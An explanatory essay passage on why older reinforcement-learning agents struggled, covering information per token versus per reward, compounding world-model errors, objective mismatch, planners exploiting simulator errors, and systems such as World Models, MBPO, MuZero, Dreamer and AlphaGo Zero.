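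RL still has to teach the model mostly local knowledge and reliability. For example, a particular company may reject claims without an attached receipt, or want the client's name in the comment field. The model could learn such rules from a few dozen rollouts, but not from reading.

Yao's talk compares this with the alternatives. A hand-written agent can require domain experts to write up to millions of lines of rules, and an agent that learns by trial and error needs millions of training iterations. Both generalize poorly. If the company renames "expense type" to "category" and moves it to the bottom of the page, a rule that refers to the old label fails, and so does a learned habit of clicking in a certain place. A model with a concept of what the field is for should still work.

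### How much a token and a reward can teach

In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord quantified the difference between pretraining and RL in bits. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

Picking out one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes log₂ 100,000 = 16.6 bits if every token is equally likely. Pretraining gives a model the correct token at every position in the text, so the model can receive up to 16.6 bits per token. In real text some tokens are much more common than others, and Ord estimates that a model that has learned only their frequencies has about 11 bits of uncertainty per token. Context reduces this to about 3 bits for most of the training period. A model that already gives "Paris" a probability of 95% after "the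 capital of France is" gets only 0.07 bits from reading the word.

The information in the training text also differs from the information the network keeps. Ord assumes GPT-4 has roughly a trillion weights and ten trillion training tokens, which leaves room for about 3 bits per token. Ord treats the match with the other estimate as a sanity check, but it looks more like a coincidence. Patel calculates that the weights of the 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3 amount to 0.07 bits per training token, about 40 times less, so that network can't have stored more than a small fraction of the information in its training text. Karpathy calls what a model retains from training a "hazy recollection".

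A pass-or-fail reward carries far less. If the agent succeeds with probability p, the information in the result is on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The outcome of an attempt that succeeds with probability p provides the most information on average, 1 bit, when p is one half. When the agent nearly always fails, it learns almost nothing from another failure because that result was expected.

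| Success rate | Bits per rollout, at most | Average wait for a success |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 2 rollouts |
| 10% | 0.47 | 10 rollouts |
| 1% | 0.081 | 100 rollouts |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 1,000 rollouts |
| 1 in 100 million (the random form-filler) | 0.00000028 | 100 million rollouts |

Rollouts are also long. Ord notes that the first version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 12,000 tokens per problem on a mathematics competition, and a later version wrote about 23,000. At more than 10,000 tokens per rollout, RL provides less than 0.0001 bits per token, compared with about 3 in pretraining. Ord guesses that a rollout runs to a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour or two, which would make the gap a hundred times wider. *RL is more information inefficient than you thought*, a post by Patel from later in 2025, adds the problem of low success rates.

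Low success rates hurt RL because a reward only shows whether the model's answer was right, while text provides the right answer. If a model assigns probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% to three possible answers, reading the correct one provides 1.49 bits on average, while sampling one and hearing "right" or "wrong" provides 0.91. This modest difference becomes much larger with 100,000 options. A model with random weights guessing among 100,000 tokens would need about 300,000 guesses for a 95% chance of hitting the right one at least once.

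Programs that mastered Go from scratch had two advantages that a web agent lacks. An agent that plays against itself wins about half its games, so its results stay near the top of the table. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind trained without human games, also learned from more than wins and losses. It used the exact rules to search ahead at every move and trained its network to predict what the search would choose, so each game gave it detailed feedback on every move. The result was still narrow, as Ord points out. DeepMind's superhuman Go program couldn't play tic-tac-toe, and training the company's Atari agent on one game usually made it worse at learning another.

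The argument about bits explains less of why older agents failed than it appears to. It applies directly to model-free agents, which learn only from the reward. An agent that learns a world model also has to predict what it will see next, so it can learn from every step, successful or not. A NetHack screen has 24 rows of 80 characters, so predicting the next screen provides plenty of bits, but they are mostly about the wrong things. An agent that keeps dying on the first level gets detailed information about that level and none about the levels below it. People who play NetHack have seen those levels and written about them at length. The advantage of text over the agent's own experience therefore comes less from the number of bits per step than from its being a record of what people who got further have seen.

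### Bits of selection

Another way to divide the credit between pretraining and RL is to compare how much each raises the probability of success, counting each doubling as one bit of selection. Supporters of the view that concepts are the hard part illustrate this method with invented numbers.

Suppose a task has a single acceptable answer, 20 tokens long. With a vocabulary of 100,000, a random network produces it with a probability of 1 in 100,000²⁰, or 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Suppose pretraining raises this to 0.1%, and RL then raises it to 90%. The shares are

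$$\log_2\frac{10^{-3}}{10^{-100}} \approx 322 \text{ bits}, \qquad \log_2\frac{0.9}{10^{-3}} \approx 10 \text{ bits}$$

Measured in this unit, pretraining accounted for 97% of the improvement. The calculation shows how unlikely competent behavior is for a network that starts with no training, but it has some odd properties as a measure of what matters.

The ratio depends heavily on the length of the answer. If the same answer took 40 tokens to write, a random network's chance of producing it would be 10⁻²⁰⁰, and pretraining's share would rise to 654 bits, although the task would be no harder. Most of those bits go toward writing language instead of gibberish. Someone who wants an expense claim filed cares instead about the last 10 bits, which raise the agent's success rate from 1 in 1,000 to 9 in 10.

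RL's share is just as easy to inflate. If a pretrained model gets each step of a 20-step task right 10% of the time, its chance of completing the task is 10⁻²⁰, which in practice is zero. If RL raises the success rate of each step to 95%, the agent completes the task 36% of the time. That counts as a 65-bit contribution from RL, even though RL only made the model more reliable at steps it could already take. RL also couldn't have started with the full task, because in practice the model would never have earned a reward. Somebody would have had to train it on shorter pieces first. A separate body of experiments addresses what to conclude about RL from cases like this.

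In one important respect, the measure supports the view that agents lacked concepts. Whatever the exact numbers, RL can't begin until success is likely enough to occur in a sample of attempts, and in a rich domain something other than RL has to make it that likely.

### Why a few bits can be enough

RL improves language models far more than one would expect if a unit of computation taught a model only a millionth as much in RL as in pretraining. OpenAI used RL to produce o1 and o3, which were much better than earlier models at hard mathematics. About ten RL updates are often enough to noticeably improve a language model's success on a task, whereas ten steps of pretraining are not. A few hundred or thousand RL updates can take the model from barely managing the task to doing it almost perfectly.

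Ord recognized the difficulty and gave several reasons for caution. The figures are upper limits, and a model may learn less than the limit in either kind of training. A reward for partial success can carry more than one bit, although Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits. Some information is also more valuable than other information. Knowing whether the agent succeeded is nearly always useful for a task, while knowing the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board is useful for almost nothing.

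Pretraining trains a network to predict every token, and most tokens have nothing to do with any particular task. A model learns about filing expense claims only as a by-product of learning about everything else people write about. The reward in RL carries at most one bit, but that bit is about the task. Pretraining therefore provides much more information than RL, but with a lower ratio of signal to noise for any given task.

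Part of the evidence for this answer comes from comparing RL with fine-tuning a model to predict every token in its own successful rollouts. Proponents report that fine-tuning works less well, even though it seems to provide far more information than a single reward does. They infer that the objective makes the difference, because both methods use the same data.

The policy-gradient formula suggests a more specific reason. If A is 1 for every success and 0 for every failure, the update is exactly next-token training on the successful rollouts. RL also subtracts the average reward. In the expense claim, this subtraction made the pushes on the date tokens cancel out, so only the choice about the receipt got a net push. Without it, every token in a successful rollout gets a push, and the irrelevant pushes cancel only over a large number of rollouts. So RL filters out noise by comparing successes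 with failures, and a single number per rollout would not do this on its own. The rewards are noisy too. A rollout can fail because the model got one tool command slightly wrong after an otherwise perfect attempt, and it can succeed by luck.

This answer also implies a limit on what RL can do. A few bits of relevant information from rewards can teach a model to choose better among things it can already do, but they are far too few to teach it English. An agent that starts from scratch has to learn everything from that little information, including how to see and what a button is. This is consistent with older agents needing millions of steps to learn games that a person picks up in minutes. It may also explain why larger networks helped language models so much and those agents comparatively little, since extra capacity doesn't help a network that gets too little information to fill it.

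Developers act as though the starting point matters this much. Many now add a stage called mid-training between pretraining and RL, in which the model learns to predict material that resembles the tasks ahead. Zhang, Yu and colleagues analyze this stage mathematically in *Learning to Reason as Action Abstractions with Scalable Mid-Training RL* and propose that effective mid-training identifies a compact set of useful actions, from which RL can then select quickly. By the table above, if mid-training on records of people filling in forms raises an agent's success rate from 0.1% to 10%, the agent can learn about 40 times as much from each rollout.

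These claims are not equally well supported. The cancellation and the need for an occasional success both follow from the formula, and the rapid gains from RL are commonly observed. The claim that noise from irrelevant tokens stops pretraining from making a model better at any one task is a conjecture. So is the picture that often accompanies it, in which the noise carries the network past the entrance to a narrow valley and RL lets it enter. Even if RL only has to move the weights a short distance, that small change can make a large difference to what a large model does.

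### What kind of prior was missing

"Concepts" may be too narrow a word for what pretraining provides. Karpathy told Patel that pretraining gives a network knowledge and also develops internal algorithms for spotting and continuing patterns, which let it learn from whatever input it is given. He suspects that the knowledge is partly a handicap, because models rely on it when they should be working something out. He thinks a better system would keep the algorithms as a "cognitive core" and look up the facts. If he is right, the older agents' main problem was that they lacked the algorithms to learn about floating eyes from a sentence, rather than that they had no prior knowledge of them.

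Animals give us reason to doubt that concepts must come before experience. Karpathy argued that animals have a great deal built in, since a zebra can run within minutes of birth, and called pretraining "crappy evolution", a practical substitute for a process that nobody can rerun. Patel objected that human DNA holds about three gigabytes, far too little to specify every connection in a brain. Evolution must therefore have supplied mostly a method for acquiring knowledge, whereas pretraining supplies the knowledge itself. Karpathy granted much of this. If people build most of their concepts during their lives, then an agent could in principle do so without any text, as Sutton believes it should. The bits argument doesn't exclude that, because a child gets far more information from watching the world than from rewards.

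Text also contains a lot of information about how to act. NetHack players have written that a floating eye paralyzes anyone who hits it, but they have also written "don't hit it". A model that has read both may play well because it understands the monster or because it repeats the advice. Similarly, the pretrained agent filling in the expense form may have an idea of what saving does, or may just have learned that "save" comes last. The view that agents lacked concepts depends on understanding being the main reason pretrained agents succeed. A good test would be a domain where people have described how everything behaves but nobody has described how to win.

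The poor NetHack scores of 2026 are only indirect evidence about the other half of the view, that behavior takes little training to shape, because the models' weights stayed fixed and nobody had tried to shape their behavior with RL on the game. A proper test would train one of those models on NetHack by RL and count the steps. If the model overtook AutoAscend within a few thousand games, that would strongly support the claim. If it needed billions of steps, as the Kakao Brain networks did, its concepts would have helped much less than the view implies.

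## The view that the models were inaccurate and planning exploited their errors

Many researchers who built learned world models blame prediction errors rather than missing concepts. They point out that an agent can describe its environment well and still fail, because it predicts the next step slightly wrong and then plans on that prediction. If they are right, the older agents needed better models and more careful planning, and did not need text written by people.

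Zhao, Liu and colleagues noted in *A Consciousness-Inspired Planning Agent for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that model-based agents had typically performed worse than model-free ones, with a few recent exceptions. Janner, Fu and colleagues argued in *When to Trust Your Model* (2019) that model-based agents learn quickly at first, but errors in the learned model then limit how good the policy can get. More data would make the model more accurate, but Plaat and colleagues point out that collecting it gives up the sample efficiency that was the reason for having a model.

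### How small errors grow

Suppose a model predicts each step correctly 99% of the time, and one wrong step makes every later step wrong. The model then gets a 10-step prediction right 90% of the time, a 100-step prediction 37% of the time, and a 500-step prediction less than 1% of the time.

The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002, limits how far such errors can distort an agent's estimate of what a policy is worth:

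$$\big|V_{\text{model}}-V_{\text{real}}\big| \;\le\; \frac{\epsilon_R+\gamma\,\epsilon_P\,V_{\max}/2}{1-\gamma}$$

The left side is the difference between a policy's value in the model and its value in the real environment, from any starting state. The terms on the right are as follows.

- γ is the discount.
- ε_R is the reward error, the largest difference between the predicted and the real reward for any state and action.
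- ε_P is the transition error. For one state and action, add up the differences between the predicted and the real probability of every possible next state. The transition error is the largest such sum for any state and action.
- V_max is the largest possible value, which is the maximum reward divided by 1 − γ.

If a monster throws a fireball 9.5% of the time and the model assigns this a probability of 10%, the probabilities of throwing and not throwing are each off by 0.005, so the errors sum to 0.01. The formula divides by two because this sum counts the misplaced probability twice, once for each outcome.

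With a discount of 0.99 and rewards of up to 1, the maximum value is 100. If the model predicts rewards perfectly and has a transition error of 0.01, the numerator is 0.99 × 0.01 × 100 / 2 = 0.495, and dividing by 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 gives 49.5. A model that misplaces half a percent of the probability at each step could therefore misjudge a policy's value by almost half of the maximum.

This is a worst case, in which the model is wrong by the full amount at every step and every error pushes the value in the same direction. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, showed that the lemma also overstates this worst case. The usual proof adds up the probability that the model misplaces at each step without capping the total at 100%. Their corrected bound gives 33.1 for the same numbers, and they describe an environment where the error is that large. In the true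 environment, the agent stays forever in a state that gives a reward of 1 per step, for a value of 100. The model adds a 0.5% chance at each step of falling into a state that never gives any reward, which lowers the estimate to 66.9.

| Discount | Maximum value | Simulation lemma | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 49.5 | 33.1 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 4,995 | 833 |

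The table uses a transition error of 0.01 throughout. An agent that looks about ten steps ahead can tolerate this error, but one that looks a thousand steps ahead may learn almost nothing from its model. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the transition term in the lemma grows with the square of the horizon, while a reward error is less serious. Planning can double the effect of these errors, because the model may overrate the policy that the agent chooses and underrate the best one.

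The accumulation of errors may not be enough to explain failure on long tasks. In *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang (2024) argues that it can't be what sets learned models apart, because nearly every method that learns from single steps accumulates errors over the horizon, and popular model-free methods can be worse in theory than model-based ones. If learned models do worse in practice, the likely cause is the kind of error they make at each step.

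### Accurate about the wrong things

The theory assumes a model that gives probabilities for the possible next states. Many deep RL models instead output a single prediction and are trained to match what happened as closely as possible, for instance in the brightness of each pixel. If a monster moves left half the time and right half the time, the prediction that is closest on average shows a faint monster in both places. The game never shows such a screen, but the model has to base its next prediction on it.

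Jiang suggests that training a model to predict states close to the true ones works well when similar states have similar values. A robot whose leg is half a degree off the predicted angle is in nearly the same situation as the one predicted. In NetHack, by contrast, a model that correctly predicts every character on the screen except the one for a floating eye is 99.95% accurate, but that one error may get the agent killed. This could explain why learned models did well on simulated robots long before they did well in games.

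Even a model that gives proper probabilities can be accurate about things that matter little for earning reward. Designers train the model to predict the next state but then use it to collect reward, and success at one doesn't guarantee success at the other. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 1,000 models of a cart that balances a pole and 2,400 models of a simulated running animal. Accuracy over the whole range of possible states had no clear relation to the reward that a planner earned with the model. The relation was stronger when they measured accuracy only on data from expert performances.

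The researchers then took a good model of the cart, with which a planner earned a reward of 176, compared with about 180 for an expert. They used an optimization program to adjust the network's last layer, about 1% of its parameters, to reduce the planner's reward without making the predictions worse. The reward fell to 98, and the model's measured accuracy improved slightly.

The attack proves that a standard accuracy score can miss a disastrous flaw, but it doesn't show how often ordinary training produces one. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) provides better evidence on that point. It surveys many later studies and concludes that accuracy is often uncorrelated with the quality of the agent's actions. One remedy is to make the model most accurate where it matters. Lambert and colleagues tried this by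 giving more weight to states near an expert's route, which helped when data was scarce, but someone who already has that route hardly needs the planner.

### How planners exploit errors

A planner picks the plan that scores best under its model, and a plan can score best because the model overrates it. The errors that affect planning are therefore not a random sample of the model's errors.

Suppose every plan available to an agent is worth 10 points, and the model's estimates of their worth have independent errors with a standard deviation of 2 points. On average, the estimate for a random plan is 10, but the highest estimate is about 13 among 10 plans, about 16.5 among 1,000, and nearly 20 among a million. The agent still earns 10 points whichever plan it picks, so using more computation to search more plans increases the overestimate without improving the result.

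The best-known case comes from *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), which revived interest in agents that practice inside a neural network. Its agent has three parts. A vision network compresses each frame of a game into a few dozen numbers. A memory network takes these numbers and the agent's action, and predicts probabilities for the next compressed frame. A controller with about a thousand weights picks the actions. Ha and Schmidhuber trained the first two parts on 10,000 rollouts of random play, without any rewards. They then trained the controller with an evolutionary algorithm, which tries many variants and builds on the ones that score best.

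At first, the model only supplied information to the controller, which practiced in the real racing game. The agent scored 906 on average and was the first known to reach the 900 needed to solve the game. When the controller received the compressed frame but not the memory network's internal state, the agent scored 632 and wobbled around corners.

In the second experiment, the controller practiced entirely inside the model. The game was a scene from Doom in which monsters throw fireballs across a room, and the agent scores a point for each step it survives, up to 2,100. In early trials, the agent found movements that kept the model's monsters from ever throwing a fireball, or made fireballs vanish as they formed, although these movements have no such effect in the real game.

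Ha and Schmidhuber's remedy was to make the model less predictable. A setting called temperature controls how much randomness goes into each predicted frame.

| Temperature | Average score inside the model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random policy | – | 210 |

At the lowest temperature, the model's monsters never attacked, so the agent got a nearly perfect score in the model but did worse than random play in the real game. Raising the temperature made the model more random, so exploits stopped working reliably and the agent had to learn to dodge. At a temperature of 1.15, it beat the best published score of 820, although its results varied widely between attempts. Too much randomness made the model too hard to learn in. The right temperature can't be determined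 from the model alone, so researchers have to find it by testing in the real game.

Random play was enough to train this model because the Doom task takes place entirely in one room. Ha and Schmidhuber acknowledged that in harder environments an agent can see most of the world only after learning how to reach it, and they proposed alternating between playing in the real environment and training the model further. This corrects the model's errors about a new area only after the agent has reached it.

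Acting in the real environment corrects some model errors automatically. If the corridor agent's model contains a shortcut that doesn't exist, the agent will try to take it, hit a wall and add the wall to its model. But a model can go on missing a shortcut that does exist, as in Sutton's maze, where agents without an exploration bonus never found the new shortcut.

### When a model beats stored experience

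Even a fairly accurate model is useful only if it improves on simpler ways of using the same data. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues, 2019) seemed at the time to show clearly that a model could do this. It introduced SimPLe, an agent that learns to predict the video of an Atari game and trains its policy only on the predictions. SimPLe got about 100,000 real interactions per game, or two hours of play. In most games it beat the best model-free methods given the same experience, and in some its score was more than ten times higher.

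van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019), in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, found this surprising. Many model-free agents keep a memory of real steps and learn from each one repeatedly, a technique called experience replay. If an agent asks even a perfect model only about steps that it has already taken, it gets back exactly what it would find in its memory. An imperfect model should do no better. (The corridor agent's model is this kind of memory, which is why its errors never came up.)

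To test the argument, they adapted Rainbow, the model-free agent that SimPLe had beaten, to small amounts of data. Its original settings were meant for 50 million interactions. The new version learned from its memory after every interaction instead of every fourth, started learning much earlier, and passed rewards back over 20 steps instead of 3. It matched SimPLe after 70,000 interactions, was about 25% ahead at 100,000, and did better in 17 of the 26 games. It also used less computation, with 3.2 million replayed steps against SimPLe's 15.2 million simulated ones.

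SimPLe's lead therefore came largely from comparison with a poorly tuned baseline. Van Hasselt and colleagues still saw a use for models. A model can generalize to states that are missing from the agent's memory and let the agent look ahead before it acts. An error then leads to one bad decision, but the agent doesn't store the imagined result as if it were experience. Zhao and colleagues chose this kind of planning for the same reason, since what they call "delusional" transitions can corrupt an agent's value estimates if it learns from them.

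### Short rollouts and ensembles

Janner and colleagues took the opposite approach and showed that learning from simulated experience can work if each simulation is short. In their method, MBPO (model-based policy optimization), the agent repeats the following steps.

1. Act in the real environment and store every step.
2. Train several networks on the stored steps. Each network sees a different random sample of the data and predicts a range of outcomes.
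3. Pick a stored state at random and simulate a few steps from it with the current policy, using a randomly chosen network for each step.
4. Train the policy on many such short rollouts with a standard model-free method.

Short simulations can start from real states anywhere in a task, so even a thousand-step task no longer needs a thousand-step simulation. The group of networks, called an ensemble, guards against exploitation. Their predictions are similar where data is plentiful but diverge where it is scarce, so an action that exploits one network's error will usually fail under another's predictions.

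MBPO needed 300,000 steps on a simulated four-legged robot to reach the performance that the underlying model-free method reached after 3 million. A one-legged robot learned to hop from the equivalent of 14 minutes of experience. When Janner and colleagues removed the model but kept the same number of policy updates, learning was much slower. Predicting a single step ahead gave much of the benefit, but 500-step simulations were too inaccurate to learn from.

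It is surprising that single model steps from stored states helped, since van Hasselt and colleagues had identified this as the use in which a model should add least. These steps probably helped because MBPO uses its model to predict what would happen if the agent now acted differently in an old situation, which stored experience doesn't show. Robot physics is also smooth, so a network can use the movements it has seen to guess the result of a slightly different one.

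Janner and colleagues' first error bound did not predict this success, because it implied that the best length for a simulated rollout was zero. They could justify using the model only after measuring how well it generalized. Worst-case bounds are therefore a poor guide to how accurate a model has to be. However, *World Models*, a broad survey by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), still lists compounding errors among the field's persistent problems.

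### MuZero and EfficientZero

DeepMind's MuZero, introduced in 2019, doesn't predict pixels, since predicting every pixel can waste effort on details that don't matter. One network turns the board or screen into an internal state. A second takes an internal state and an action and predicts the next internal state and reward. A third estimates the value of an internal state and outputs a policy for it. To choose a move, MuZero searches ahead through these internal states, running 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari.

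MuZero trains by starting from a position in a stored game and feeding in the next five actions the agent took. It then adjusts its networks so that their predictions match the rewards that followed, later value estimates, and the moves the search preferred. This training does not require the internal states to resemble the board.

MuZero played Go, chess and shogi at least as well as AlphaZero, a similar program that had the exact rules, and it set a new record across 57 Atari games. The board games are close to a controlled test of the inaccuracy view, because DeepMind replaced the exact rules with a learned model and the program played no worse. Learned models can therefore work for long tasks, at least in games with simple rules and no randomness.

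This training method has trouble with randomness. Jiang gives an example that amounts to two rooms, each with two levers. In one room the left lever gives a reward of 1 and the right lever gives 0, and in the other room the rewards are swapped. The agent is equally likely to enter either room, and it can always get 1 if it looks around first. NetHack has many situations like this. A true model that simulates a room at random picks the wrong one half the time, so its average squared error is 0.5. A false model with a single room, where either lever gives 0.5, has an average squared error of 0.25. Training on rewards alone therefore favors a model in which looking around is useless.

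MuZero also learned slowly. Its record Atari run took 20 billion frames per game, more than ten years of continuous play. Its model was trained to predict only rewards, values and policies, which gave it little to learn from when rewards were rare. In 2021, researchers at Tsinghua University and Berkeley introduced EfficientZero, which also trained the model's predicted internal state to match the one the network computes from the real next frame. This provides feedback at every step, even when there is no reward. EfficientZero averaged about 190% of human performance over 26 Atari games after two hours of play in each. Of its three main changes to MuZero, this extra training on internal states made the most difference.

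### Dreamer

The Dreamer agents, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues have developed since 2019, still predict pixels. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes them as merging Ha and Schmidhuber's separate vision and memory networks into one model that learns both jobs together. This model predicts the next internal state from the last internal state and action. It then uses the predicted state to predict the reward, whether the attempt is over, and the image on the screen.

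Dreamer trains its policy on the model's internal states instead of images. Starting from states computed from real experience, it imagines about 15 steps ahead and learns from the imagined rewards. A value network estimates the rewards beyond that point, so the agent can pursue distant goals without long simulations. MBPO takes the same precaution of keeping simulations short. From the second version of Dreamer on, part of the internal state consists of choices among fixed categories. These suit events that either happen or don't, such as a monster attacking, and avoid blurring the two outcomes into one.

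DreamerV3 (2023) was designed to work in different environments without new settings. Earlier agents usually needed to be retuned for each environment, partly because rewards differ in size. DreamerV3 rescales its predictions so that large and small rewards cause similar updates, and Hafner and colleagues ran it with the same settings on more than 150 tasks.

One of their experiments bears directly on objective mismatch. They stopped either the reward and value predictions or the image predictions from shaping the model's internal states, and performance fell much further when they stopped the image predictions. Predicting everything on the screen may waste effort, but the network learned most of what it needed by doing so. Objective mismatch is a real problem, but training a model only on what matters for reward is a poor solution when the agent has little experience of reward. Proponents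 of the view that agents lacked concepts would expect this result.

### Diamonds in Minecraft

To get a diamond in Minecraft, a player has to collect wood, make a table and a wooden pickaxe, dig stone for a better pickaxe, find iron, smelt it in a furnace, make an iron pickaxe and dig deep underground. This takes a skilled person over 20 minutes. DreamerV3 was the first agent to do it from scratch, though Hafner and colleagues made the game easier in several ways.

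- The agent received a list of the items it carried, along with its health and hunger, in addition to a small image.
- It chose from 25 actions instead of using a mouse and keyboard, and making a tool took a single action.
- Blocks broke much faster than in the normal game, because an agent that tries actions at random will hardly ever hold down a key for hundreds of steps.
- The agent earned a reward of 1 for the first time in each attempt that it reached each of 12 milestones, from the first log to the diamond. It also gained or lost small amounts with its health.

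Each DreamerV3 agent trained for 100 million steps, or 58 days of continuous play at the game's normal 20 steps per second. In the first results Hafner and colleagues published, 24 of 40 agents found at least one diamond, the earliest after 29 million steps. Even the most successful agent was far from reliable, finding diamonds in six of at least 2,700 attempts. In a later version of the results, every agent found at least one diamond.

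The simplifications can't explain the whole result. Hafner and colleagues gave several model-free agents the same version of the game and the same number of steps, and none found a diamond, although some got as far as the iron pickaxe. DreamerV3 also faced a newly generated world in every attempt, so it could not memorize where the iron was. It must instead have had internal variables that represented iron, trees and stone wherever they appeared.

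DreamerV3's success in Minecraft is the strongest counterexample to the claim that agents need pretrained concepts, because Minecraft is a rich domain and DreamerV3 learned the concepts it needed from its own experience. This success is weaker evidence against the view's other claim, that acquiring concepts takes most of the effort. DreamerV3 got most of its knowledge from predicting what it would see, and its policy then learned from relatively few rewards. In that respect it resembles a pretrained language model, except that it had to collect its own training data.

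The agent could collect that data because it was rewarded at each milestone. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent that has mastered one milestone has a 10% chance of stumbling on the next on each attempt. It would need about 120 attempts to reach the diamond with a reward at every milestone, but if only the diamond were rewarded, its chance of getting there by luck would be one in a trillion. Someone who knew the game had worked out the route and assigned rewards to the steps along it. Although the agent started without concepts, it did not have to discover that digging up stone is a step towards getting diamonds.

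### Dreamer 4

Hafner, Wilson Yan and Timothy Lillicrap removed most of these simplifications in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), which introduced Dreamer 4. The agent sees only the screen and uses the ordinary mouse and keyboard controls, and blocks break at normal speed. It never practices in the real game, but learns in three stages from about 2,500 hours of recorded human play. A large network first learns to predict the video. It then learns to imitate the players' actions and to predict rewards for a series of tasks. In the last stage, it improves its policy by RL inside its own predictions.

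Dreamer 4 got a diamond in Minecraft in 0.7% of its hour-long attempts, and practice inside its world model made it better than imitation alone. This is a demanding test of whether a policy exploits its model's errors, because the agent had no real play to correct them. It also did better than an earlier OpenAI agent pretrained on far more video. Evidently, a world model can now be accurate enough for an agent to practice a task thousands of steps long.

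However, Dreamer 4 no longer learns from scratch. When the researchers removed the shortened controls and the practice in the real game, they added recordings of human players, which show what iron looks like and how to reach it. The work also suggests that most of what the model needs can come from video alone. The network learned the effects of the controls nearly as well when only 100 hours of the recordings included the players' actions. In another test, the actions came only from Minecraft's ordinary landscape, and the network still predicted their effects fairly well in the game's two other worlds, which appeared in its training only as video without actions. Such generalization is good evidence of a concept, which the network acquired through pretraining.

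### One environment at a time

DreamerV3 learned Minecraft on a single graphics processor in about nine days, using a tiny fraction of the computation needed to train a large language model. Even if each of its 150 tasks had taken as long, the total would be under four years on one processor. Defenders of the pretraining view object that agents like DreamerV3 learn one environment at a time and need a great deal of computation to do it, but the second point is partly wrong. For anyone who needs only one skill, learning from scratch takes less computation than pretraining.

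DreamerV3 needed at least 17 days of play to get its first diamond, while the Gemini agents that finished the entire game took about 27 hours. This difference in experience hardly matters in Minecraft, where simulated play is easy to generate. It would matter a great deal for an agent that files expense claims, because nobody can run a company's real website at a hundred times normal speed, and 100 million practice clicks on it would submit many false claims.

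The other half of the reply is more convincing. DreamerV3 uses the same settings for every task, but each task gets a new network with random weights. Nothing a network learns in 58 days of Minecraft carries over to the next game, even if that game also has trees, caves and pickaxes. Researchers have used the method this way, but that doesn't prove it can't do more. A fair test would train one Dreamer agent from scratch on many games in turn, then count how many steps it needs to learn an unfamiliar one. If the number fell steadily as the agent gained experience, the agent would be building up general concepts without any human data. If the number stayed the same, the agent would have to learn a new set of concepts from scratch for every website it visited.

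## The view that human knowledge is the wrong source

Richard Sutton thinks an agent should get its concepts from its own experience and keep revising them for as long as it runs. In his view, hand-engineered world models failed because people built them, and pretraining on text repeats the mistake in another form.

### The Bitter Lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton describes a pattern he sees across 70 years of AI research. Researchers build what they know about a problem into a program. This helps at first, and they find it satisfying. Then progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge may even get in the way. The breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, scaling up search or learning. In the 1970s, for example, the US defense research agency DARPA sponsored a speech recognition competition. Entries with built-in knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract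 lost to statistical methods that did far more computation.

Sutton's argument rests on the falling price of computation. Suppose expert knowledge makes a program as good as a plain one with ten times the computation. If the price halves every 18 months, the plain program will be that good in five years for the same money. But the expert program can use the cheaper computers too, so it should still be ahead. Sutton's conclusion therefore also requires that built-in knowledge stop a program from making full use of extra computation. He argues that such knowledge complicates a program in ways that make it harder to scale, and that researchers who are attached to it neglect general methods. He told Patel in *Richard Sutton – Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end* (2025) that he was speculating about the researchers' psychology.

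One of Sutton's main examples also supports his argument less clearly than it seems to. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 by massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to program in human understanding of chess. But Deep Blue also contained plenty of that understanding. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes it as very similar to later programs such as Stockfish, which judged positions by hand-designed features. It took another 20 years for a program without such features to beat the best programs that used them.

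Sutton thinks designers should leave out not only expert rules but even simple ideas about space, objects or other agents, because these things are endlessly complex in reality. Designers should build in only the methods for discovering them. He doesn't object to world models themselves. The agent he described to Patel learns one from everything it senses, not just from rewards. His criticism applies to models like those of STRIPS and the Pitfall agent, which could grow only when a person added an operator or a relation.

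NetHack fits the first half of Sutton's pattern, since AutoAscend's hand-written rules beat every neural network in 2021 but couldn't finish the game. The second half is harder to judge, because the language model that finally won was trained with enormous amounts of both computation and human writing.

### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

The best evidence for Sutton's view comes from Go, because DeepMind built strong programs both with and without human games. AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, first learned to predict experts' moves and then improved by playing against itself. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero, which started from random weights, used no human games, and took only the stones on the board as input.

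1. In each position, the network assigns a probability to every move and estimates the chance of winning.
2. A search runs 1,600 simulations from that position. It favors moves that the network rates highly, that have led to good positions so far, or that it has seldom tried. It uses the rules of Go to work out what each move leads to.
3. The program picks a move according to how often the search tried it.
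4. When the game is over, the network trains to match the search's preferences and to predict the winner. The next games use the improved network.

The search usually finds better moves than the network's first guess, so the network has stronger play to learn from. AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours of training. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0.

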